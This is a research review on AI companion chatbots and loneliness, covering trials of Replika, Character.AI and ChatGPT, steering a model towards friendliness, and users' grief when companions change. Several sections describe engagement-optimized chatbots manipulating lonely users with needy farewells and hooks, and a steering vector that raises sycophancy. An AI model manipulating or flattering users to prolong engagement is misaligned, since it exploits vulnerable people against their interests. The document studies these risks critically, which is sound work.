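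Her case also shows why it matters what a chatbot is compared with. Many users are choosing between a chatbot and nobody, though critics tend to compare it with a good friend. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* describes how AI companions can meet a need for security in people who find human relationships threatening or unpredictable. For people who have been emotionally neglected, a companion that responds reliably can feel restorative. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3 percent of Replika users said that the app had helped prevent their suicide. Such reports cannot establish what would have happened without the app, but they suggest that restricting companions could also do serious harm.

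Disapproval of companion chatbots may itself harm their users. Manoli and colleagues note that Replika users often hesitate to tell other people about their companion because they expect a negative reaction. A user who hides the relationship has one more thing they cannot discuss with friends. Pataranutaporn and colleagues therefore call for a non-judgmental approach that protects vulnerable users while respecting their freedom to form the connections that suit them.

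Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, reject the idea that these products serve users' autonomy. They argue that companion apps promise intimacy, but their design rules out a truly reciprocal relationship. This objection is serious for a user who wants to be loved in return, but less so for the widow, who may want only an easy conversation before bed.

A different weakness of the autonomy argument is that it covers only what the user has chosen. The widow who chose a companion for her evenings did not choose to have its replies adjusted, month by month, towards whatever keeps her up later. Respect for her choice is no reason to allow such a change, which she may not be able to detect.

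### Relief as leverage

A chatbot can do a lonely person real good and thereby give the company that runs it power over them, because the more it helps, the more the user loses by leaving. Similarly, a commuter may sensibly depend on the only train line into the city, but the operator can still raise the fare. Critics can therefore accept every result in the loneliness experiments and still worry about manipulation.

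The relief and the bond may have the same source. Feeling heard seems to explain much of the relief, and Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports research suggesting that feeling understood and validated by a chatbot also makes people feel closer to it. If so, a developer could not easily remove the bond and keep the relief. The narrative review *Human 2.0?* describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps, in which overreliance was higher among lonelier people and among those who felt the relationship improved their well-being.

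Lonely users may also give chatbots higher ratings. De Freitas and colleagues analysed app-store reviews of six chatbots and found that reviews mentioning loneliness gave each chatbot more stars on average than other reviews did. Replika averaged 4.7 stars in reviews that mentioned loneliness and 4.0 in those that didn't. The apps may help lonely people most, or lonely people may be more generous reviewers. Either way, a developer who trained or selected a chatbot for high ratings would be rewarding whatever pleases lonely users.

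What pleases users may well be good for them. In the week-long experiment, people who sent more messages reported more relief, so training for longer conversations could sometimes favour the more helpful replies. But once a user feels better and wants to go to bed, training for longer conversations still rewards replies that keep the user talking, whereas training for relief does not.

De Freitas and colleagues set up their chatbot to be caring and friendly, and they caution that apps optimized for other purposes might not relieve loneliness as much. Defenders of companion chatbots therefore need evidence from products that companies have optimized for engagement. Even the study's chatbot sent a message such as "Are you still there?" after two minutes of silence. This is harmless in a 15-minute experiment, but a company could use the same feature to draw people back late at night.

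A loneliness score taken straight after a chat cannot distinguish a companion that leaves people less lonely from one that makes them need another chat the next day. A better trial would randomly assign lonely adults to a chatbot trained either to keep users coming back or to make them feel heard. Researchers would measure loneliness the next morning, before any new conversation, and later ask everyone to stop using the chatbot for a week. If both groups were equally well off and found it equally easy to stop, there would be much less reason to worry about leverage. There would be more reason to worry if the chatbot trained to keep users coming back were harder to give up but left people no less lonely.

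## Do loneliness and mind attribution make users easier to influence?

In 2007, well before chatbots could hold a conversation, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three things lead people to anthropomorphize. First, people know the human mind better than any other, so they fall back on that knowledge when something unfamiliar seems to act by itself. Second, they want to understand and predict what it will do, which is easier if they credit it with intentions. Third, they want company. If the theory is right, people who have too little human contact should see more human qualities in a pet, a robot or a chatbot.

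Experiments that Epley and his colleagues published in 2008 supported the idea that needing company leads people to anthropomorphize. Lonelier people attributed more human qualities to technological gadgets. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the team also tried to create the need for company by telling some participants that they were the type to end up alone, with few close relationships. Those participants then saw more mind in nonhuman things. This is better evidence than the correlation with gadgets because the researchers induced the fear of loneliness themselves. In 2013, Eyssel and Reich similarly reported that people anthropomorphized a robot more after writing about a time they had felt lonely.

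Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci replicated the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism in 2016 and found that reminding people of their social connections can reduce anthropomorphism. But attachment anxiety, a fear of abandonment combined with a strong wish for closeness, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Anthropomorphism may therefore depend more on seeking company than on lacking it.

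### Three weeks with Replika or word games

The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano tested this idea. Participants spent at least 10 minutes a day either chatting with Replika about whatever they liked or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. They uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, including 78 in the Replika group.

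On average, Replika made little difference. The Replika and word-game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (an 18-question measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships), or in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their social lives. The Replika group did report a stronger desire to connect after one week, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 in the word-game group, and the gap was similar after two weeks. If the chatbot had satisfied people's need for company, their desire to connect should have been lower. By the end of the third week, however, the groups no longer differed.

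People varied widely around these averages. Loneliness on the first day had almost no relation to how much people later anthropomorphized Replika (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but people with a stronger desire to connect that day tended to anthropomorphize it more (0.40). This fits the earlier result on attachment anxiety. The desire to connect did not predict how much people anthropomorphized the word games, although some players did attribute mental states to them, perhaps as they would to an opponent.

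Guingrich and Graziano also searched 29 first-day measures for the best predictors of anthropomorphism, using two statistical methods. Apart from attitudes to AI, only the desire to connect was an important predictor in both. The predictors explained 75 percent of the differences in anthropomorphism between people under one method and 35 percent under the other, more cautious method. With 29 candidate predictors and only 78 people, the higher figure is probably largely due to chance patterns in this sample.

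People who anthropomorphized Replika more reported that it had a greater effect on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.52. They mostly thought the effect was good. The correlation between anthropomorphism and a helpful effect was 0.61 after the first week and 0.71 after the third. But anthropomorphism did not predict people's scores for social health. People may have overestimated what Replika did for them, or the questionnaire may have been too general to detect the change.

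### Why the mediation analysis does not prove cause

Guingrich and Graziano combined these results in a mediation analysis. They proposed that people who want to connect anthropomorphize the chatbot more, and that the chatbot therefore affects their social lives more. The path from desire to anthropomorphism had a strength of 0.54, and the path from anthropomorphism to perceived impact had a strength of 0.30. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect:

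0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16.

Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57 percent of the total association of 0.29 between the desire to connect and perceived impact. The estimate of this indirect effect is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.33.

The trial randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, but it did not randomize who wanted company or who saw a mind in the chatbot. The mediation analysis compares people within the Replika group, who already differed in many ways. Someone enthusiastic about AI might rate Replika as humanlike and as good for their friendships without the first opinion causing the second. The social benefit could also come first. A shy person who finds it easier to talk to colleagues after two weeks of practice might come to think more highly of Replika. Participants rated the chatbot's human qualities and its social impact in the same surveys,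 and the multiplication gives 0.16 under any of these explanations.

The word-game group gives a further reason for doubt. People who anthropomorphized the game more also thought that it had affected their social lives more, and the path strength was 0.31, practically the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships, so part of the association probably comes from general enthusiasm for the task or from a habit of giving high or low answers to every question. The path from the desire to connect to anthropomorphism is more credible, since it appeared only with the chatbot and agrees with the experiments of 2008 and 2013.

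### Changing how much mind people see

Researchers have to vary mind attribution to find out whether it has effects of its own. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had them chat for 15 minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie. Before the chat, half read that Jackie computes its answers and simulates warmth without any mind or emotion. The other half read that Jackie thinks and reflects, and that its warmth comes from a deep mind and deep emotion.

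Afterwards, participants rated how good a companion Jackie could be. Those who had read the "minded" description saw more potential for a bond in which person and chatbot feel in tune with each other, but not significantly more potential for Jackie to inspire or improve them. Both groups were sceptical overall. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion.

The result needs to be repeated with more participants. When Banks and Li asked for impressions of Jackie right after the description, the two groups mentioned signs of a mind about equally often, and many people said they could not tell yet. It is therefore unclear how much the description changed anyone's beliefs. Banks and Li also found almost no sign that loneliness strengthened the link between seeing a mind in AI and seeing it as a potential companion. If anything, the link between seeing AI as capable of thought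 and expecting to benefit from its company was stronger among people who found their lives meaningful. Both of these findings are tentative because the study had so few participants.

Finding a companion appealing also doesn't mean doing what it suggests. A person may enjoy Jackie's company and still log off at ten as planned. But the experiment is relevant to manipulation because it treats mind attribution as something a short text can change. Banks and Li cite earlier work in which simple descriptions of AI as autonomous or sentient changed it, and other work linking perceptions of an AI mind to emotional dialogue and to a companion's memory of the relationship. A chatbot itself supplies the descriptions, the dialogue and the memory. Mind attribution therefore depends partly on the user, but a chatbot's policy could also learn to increase it, like the attachment in the thirty-day calculation.

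### Lonely people and chatbot use

People often call lonely users "vulnerable" without distinguishing three claims: that lonely people use chatbots more, that the same use affects them more, and that the same manipulative message works better on them. One of these can be true without the others. Suppose a chatbot responds to goodbyes with a manipulative message that keeps any user talking for five more minutes. Someone who chats twice a week loses 10 minutes a week, while a lonely person who chats every night loses 35. The company gains more from the lonely person, even though they are no easier to manipulate.

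*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness appeared to prompt people to seek companionship from chatbots. Lonely people could therefore be overrepresented among heavy users of companion chatbots, both because they are more likely to start and because using chatbots this way may keep them lonely or make them lonelier.

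In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. Only 11.8 percent named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Surveys that ask only about people's main purpose may therefore miss much of the use of chatbots for company.

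The study measured people's social networks by asking how many relatives and friends they felt able to talk to about private matters, which is closer to measuring isolation than loneliness. People with fewer confidants did not use chatbots more intensively, but they were more willing to tell them personal things. They were also more likely to use them mainly for companionship, by roughly three percentage points for each standard deviation fewer confidants. Single people were slightly less likely to name companionship as their main reason. Having few confidants seems to affect what people want from Character.AI more than how much they use it.

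Not everyone who tries a companion chatbot makes a habit of it. Four weeks after the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their daily task. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 had continued with the word games (62 percent) and 14 with Replika (22 percent). At follow-up, 26 were still playing the games and six were still using Replika. This is evidence against companion apps being unusually addictive for an average adult. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because the researchers assigned Replika to these participants. The comparison is also with daily puzzles, which are themselves easy to make a habit of.

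### Are lonely people affected more?

Guingrich and Graziano tested this claim too. They used five measures, including loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions, to divide the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The more vulnerable people did not report a larger effect on their social lives. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference, and people whose relationships are suffering may not notice it. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that vulnerable users are affected more.

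The Character.AI study is larger but cannot show what caused what. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was greater among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. This could be because intense companionship use displaces human contact, or because people who feel bad seek out companionship, use it heavily and have more painful things to disclose. The extra differences for intensity and disclosure were significant only when Zhang and colleagues classified people by their stated main purpose, not when they used people's descriptions of the relationship.

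In this study, people with few confidants had lower well-being, and so did people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. But the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was about the same whatever the size of their networks. A comparison of two statistical models favoured the one without any special effect of companionship on people with small networks by about 6.5 to 1. The study therefore did not find that companion chatbots do the most harm to people with few friends, though Stanford HAI's summary is easy to misread that way. Companionship use also did not seem to make up for a lack of confidants.

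For chatbot use in general, network size did make a difference. Having more confidants went with higher well-being, but less strongly among people who used chatbots intensively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But intensive use also went with higher well-being, and more strongly among people with few confidants. The slope relating intensity of use to well-being was about 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation below average in size and 0.14 for those one standard deviation above. Defenders and critics of chatbots could therefore both cite the same coefficient, which comes from a single survey.

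An experiment on ordinary ChatGPT users suggests that chatbots can affect loneliness even when people are not looking for companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84 percent used AI mostly for productivity. The people who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

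The risk may not be limited to a lonely minority. If writing reports with ChatGPT can make people a little lonelier, then some of the association between loneliness and chatbot use is not due to lonely people being especially susceptible. The average effect does not show whether lonelier participants benefited more from the break.

How people regard a chatbot may predict its effects on them better than how lonely they are. In the Replika trial, people who saw more of a mind in the chatbot reported more impact from it, mostly good. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of a ChatGPT-like assistant in which trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it predicted worse outcomes. The two results point in opposite directions, and in both trials the researchers measured these attitudes rather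 than assigning them.

### Are they easier to manipulate?

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion apps exploit loneliness, and Kirk and colleagues warn that chatbots trained for short-term appeal may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection. Both arguments assume that a need for connection makes people easier for a chatbot to influence. None of the studies of use and well-being tests this assumption. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how Replika had affected their relationships, and Zhang and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with their lives. Neither study measured whether loneliness made people more likely to give in to a chatbot's messages.

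Lonely people might give in more because of what they tell the chatbot. In the donated Character.AI conversations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly disclosing, 61 percent concerned emotional distress and 18 percent suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". If training for engagement had reinforced pleas not to leave after a mention of abandonment, the chatbot could direct such pleas at this user without any internal representation of a lonely person. People with few confidants disclose more, so they would give the chatbot more of the cues that trigger such responses.

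Loneliness and mind attribution could also make users harder to influence. If long-term loneliness makes people distrust others, lonely users could be as suspicious of a chatbot's affection as of a new acquaintance's. Banks and Li point out that people who attribute agency to something also hold it responsible. A user who thinks that the chatbot makes plans may decide that it is trying to get something out of them and stop using it.

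A direct test has to separate how long lonely people stay from how much the manipulation adds. Imagine (with invented numbers) that lonely users stay for 6 minutes after a plain goodbye and 9 after a hook, and that other users stay for 2 and 5. Lonely users stay longest in both cases, which may look like susceptibility, but the hook adds 3 minutes for everyone:

(9 − 6) − (5 − 2) = 0.

Lonely people are easier to manipulate only if this difference is greater than zero. The same calculation for mind attribution would compare people who see a mind in the chatbot with people who don't.

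If researchers only measured who was lonely, even a positive difference would not show what caused it, which was also the problem with the mediation analysis. They could instead change how people feel or what they believe before the farewell. The descriptions of Jackie are a mild way to change how much of a mind people see in a chatbot. To make people feel lonely, asking them to write about a lonely time is easier to justify than telling them that they will end up alone. Researchers should also measure the desire to connect, because in the Replika trial that desire, not loneliness, predicted who would see a mind in the chatbot. A study that measured only loneliness could therefore miss the people most swayed by a chatbot's plea.

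## Does repeated use build dependence without benefit?

Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, whereas a manipulative farewell works or fails within minutes. Researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time to detect dependence.

The UK trials by Kirk and colleagues are the most detailed attempt so far to answer this question. The researchers tracked how much people liked the chatbot and how much they wanted it over a month, and varied how hard it tried to befriend them.

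### Steering a chatbot towards friendship

Researchers who need a warm and a cold version of a chatbot usually give the same model two sets of written instructions. This makes the degree of warmth hard to control, because nobody knows how much warmer "very warm" is than "warm", and a participant who asks the chatbot to act like a close friend may override the instructions. Kirk and colleagues instead used a *steering vector*, which changes the calculations inside the model.

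A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, of the same length, that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and λ for a multiplier, the new activations are

h′ = h + λv.

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Adding the whole vector (λ = 1) makes the model sociable and personal, and subtracting it (λ = −1) makes the model formal and distant. Values in between give intermediate doses, as in a drug trial.

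To find the vector, the researchers had language models write almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included features such as humour, claims to have feelings, personal disclosures and interest in the user. An algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made these replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more probable. The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

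A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and that its replies stayed coherent. The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's warmth changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

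The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37 to 89 percent as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5. The trials therefore cannot fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery and agreement.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model behaved roughly like the steered model at λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already on the relationship-seeking side of the scale.

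### Liking fell and wanting rose

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to conversations about their emotional lives or about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

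The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change during the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer chatbots |
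| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

The gap in engagement between the warm and cold versions shrank as people tired of the warm ones and came to like the cold ones more. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings collected after one conversation will overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth a month later, because warmth is most appealing at first.

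Falling novelty and rising attachment are both normal in a marriage, so they are not bad signs in themselves. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned that people felt less understood as the weeks passed, whereas understanding tends to grow in a good human relationship. However, most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a bond that had been growing all month.

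The study measured attachment through behavior as well as questionnaires. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 percent chose it. Those who did had reported much more separation distress, averaging 66 compared with 36 among the rest. The odds of saying goodbye were also twice as high after a month as after a single session. Politeness explains some goodbyes, and people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye fairly often, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly on average.

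Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The median 2025 model falls somewhat below that peak. If commercial products follow the same pattern, making a typical assistant slightly friendlier would increase both its popularity and its users' attachment, but developers would see only the popularity in the usual ratings.

Participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but surprisingly, this hardly changed how engaging they found it. Even without memory, warm versions seemed more personalized than cold ones. A chatbot may therefore not need to know much about a user to seem close to them.

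### Warmth changed beliefs about consciousness

After four weeks, people who had talked with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious. Their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings was also about 5 points stronger, though most participants still thought that it is not. A single session left no detectable change in this belief a month later.

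The questions were about AI assistants in general, so the chatbot's manner affected what people thought about AI systems they had never used. Random assignment also makes this stronger evidence than the correlations from the Replika trial. It shows that a chatbot's behaviour can increase mind attribution. A user who has no particular tendency to see minds in machines when they download an app may have developed some by the time the chatbot sends a needy farewell.

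### The 23 percent who liked it less and wanted it more

Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines to each person's answers, one for liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and one for wanting (separation distress). Both trends rose for 45.2 percent of people and both fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23.0 percent came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers describe as a signal that dependency is forming.

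It would be a mistake to read this as 23 percent of people becoming dependent on a friendly chatbot. The figure covers everyone in the month-long trial, including those who had the coldest version, and the classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down. Wanting rose for 68.2 percent of participants and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, they would still coincide in

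0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 0.28,

or about 28 percent of people. The observed share is lower than that, because liking and wanting usually moved together.

The randomized comparison is more informative. Kirk and colleagues expressed it as the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

There was one extra case of the pattern for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 percent of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21 percent of those with a relationship-avoiding one, so it was common even without the warmth. The effect was larger for people who had a relationship-seeking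 chatbot and also talked about their emotions, the combination closest to a companion app. This group had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding chatbot.

The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for an increase in the pattern. The p-value for warmth alone was 0.025, which a two-sided test would roughly double to 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. The p-value for the combination was 0.002 and would stay well below that threshold.

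Participants were also paid £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, so their attendance is weak evidence of whether they would have come back without pay. A person who felt sad when the week's conversations ended may partly have been sad to finish an easy paid task. But pay cannot explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots, because everyone was paid on the same terms.

A risk of one in 23 could affect millions of people if it applied to a product with hundreds of millions of users. But a "case" here is a pair of trends in someone's ratings over four weeks, and nobody checked whether these people would have found it hard to stop.

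### No improvement in psychosocial health

If people wanted a chatbot more because it benefited them, their health should have improved. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined these into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the trial was big enough to detect even a fairly small benefit.

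People who talked about their emotions felt better immediately after chatting with a warm chatbot than after chatting with a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100. This advantage shrank over the month and did not appear in the health scores.

Comparing the warm and cold versions cannot show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, so the researchers had to compare the month-long group with people who had a single session. They had not randomly assigned people to those two groups. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed policy for a month ended with slightly better emotional health, and people who discussed their emotions ended about the same. The researchers did assign the topics randomly, so the comparison between topics is more reliable. Emotional conversations led to slightly worse emotional health than policy conversations, by 0.06 standard deviations.

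The difference is very small, and Kirk and colleagues interpret it as a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. It still counts against the simple argument for companion chatbots, that regularly confiding in a sympathetic one gradually makes people feel better. But the trial used a general-purpose model, and a chatbot designed for therapy might do more good.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

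Participants in the UK trial all had about the same amount of contact with the chatbot, but those in a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had more freedom to decide how much they used ChatGPT. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

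In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reported complicated differences between the trial's conditions. For example, voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse well-being when they used it for long periods each day. The revised version of the trial paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, though with only about 109 people in each condition, the trial could have missed small effects.

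This seems to conflict with the UK finding that a warmer chatbot creates more attachment, but the UK researchers changed the chatbot's friendliness directly and had about 400 people at each dose, while an engaging voice is a milder change. Neither trial found that making the chatbot more appealing made people more or less lonely.

The amount people chose to use the chatbot did predict the outcomes. In every condition, heavier users tended to end up lonelier and more dependent and to spend less time with other people. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, this result cannot show that chatbots cause these problems, though critics often cite it as evidence that they do.

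Someone whose partner leaves them in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for two hours a night because they are lonely, and finish the month both lonelier and among the heaviest users. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start would not account for this, because the breakup happened later. Free time could also produce the pattern, for example in someone who has lost their job and the company of colleagues. In either case, taking the chatbot away might make no difference, or make them lonelier. Long conversations may also have displaced time with friends, but the correlation would look the same under all of these explanations.

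The same caution applies to the personal traits associated with worse outcomes, such as trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab add that bad outcomes were more likely among people more prone to attachment in relationships and those who saw the AI as a friend who could fit into their personal life. These traits may help identify who is at risk, but trust could as easily result from dependence as cause it.

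### Emotional use is concentrated in a small group

OpenAI also studied how people use ChatGPT outside experiments. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months. Software checked nearly 40 million interactions for signs of empathy, affection or support, without anyone at the company reading them.

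The vast majority of conversations had no such signs. Even among heavy voice users, only a small group had emotional exchanges in a large share of their conversations, and this group was more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend." An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that relationships or personal reflection came up in only 1.9 percent of messages.

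Most people are probably not at much risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot they use for recipes and spreadsheets. But harm is hard to detect when it is concentrated in a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises loneliness by 10 points among the 2 percent of users who confide in it most and doesn't affect anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by only 0.2 points. A trial with 981 ordinary users would include about 20 of the people affected and would probably miss the effect.

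### Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

To test whether chatbot use itself makes people lonelier, researchers need to decide who uses a chatbot. The two-week trial at the University of British Columbia did this with 296 first-semester students. According to UBC Psychology, the researchers chose new students because starting university puts people at risk of loneliness. The chatbot, Sam, responded to what students shared, checked in on them and validated their feelings. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with either Sam or a partner who was also a first-year student.

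The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but only the students with a human partner became less lonely. Those students were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the trial, ahead of the chatbot users and the journal writers. The chatbot users showed no particular sign of dependence. The researchers stress that the trial did not find that chatbots make people lonelier. They add that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

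A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that the first group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Participants nevertheless found the conversations pleasant.

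Because the control group lived as usual, this trial comes closer than the UK one to measuring how regular personal conversations with AI affect an average adult. The data on dinners are especially useful because people are less likely to misjudge whether they ate alone than how lonely they feel. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. The instruction to have a *personal* conversation every day may itself have made people dwell on their problems. If so, keeping a diary might have had a similar effect, but the trial had no diary group to test this.

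The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks points in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues found a reduction in loneliness at the end of the break (a coefficient of −0.10) and one at least as large two weeks after people returned to AI (−0.16). Perhaps people kept up some of the contact they had made during the break. The statistical evidence for both results was only moderate. Most participants used AI for work, so the trial shows little about emotional dependence.

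Some evidence is more favourable to companions. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a study finding that talking to Replika can relieve loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. Without a comparison group, such a fall is weak evidence, because loneliness can also decline in people who have no chatbot, as it did in the week-long experiment with Jessie. Still, given both results, a companion designed to relieve loneliness, or used by people with little other company, might do more good than the French trial suggests.

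### Twelve months of surveys

Few experiments last longer than a month, so evidence on longer periods comes mostly from surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how often people used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they felt.

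People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next one, four months later. People who had increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the survey after that. This could become a cycle in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later isolation only when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict less connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

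Surveying people repeatedly shows which change came first, but something else could still have caused both changes. For example, a slowly worsening illness might lead someone to talk to a chatbot in spring and leave them isolated by autumn. Hedrih reports that people in the survey felt less socially connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, which rules out breakups as one obvious shared cause.

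Hedrih also reports that between 26 and 30 percent of participants used chatbots socially at each survey, and that average use did not change significantly over the year. If social chatbot use typically escalated, the average should have risen. A small group could still have become much more dependent while others lost interest. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

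### When a companion changes or disappears

When a company alters or withdraws a chatbot that people are attached to, their reactions show how strong the bond had become. In February 2023, the company behind Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Users said their companions had suddenly become cold, and a *Vice* headline quoted one user as saying that it was "hurting like hell". Later that year, *Business Insider* reported that users of another companion app, Soulmate, were grieving after it shut down.

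In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual after the Replika change. This feeling predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion, and further experiments supported the connection. Users also reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. The app still worked and the companion still had its name, so users were mourning what they saw as a particular someone rather than the loss of a service.

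General assistants can provoke the same reaction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, so some people who had become attached to it for free had to pay to keep using it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. (This was separate from the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025.)

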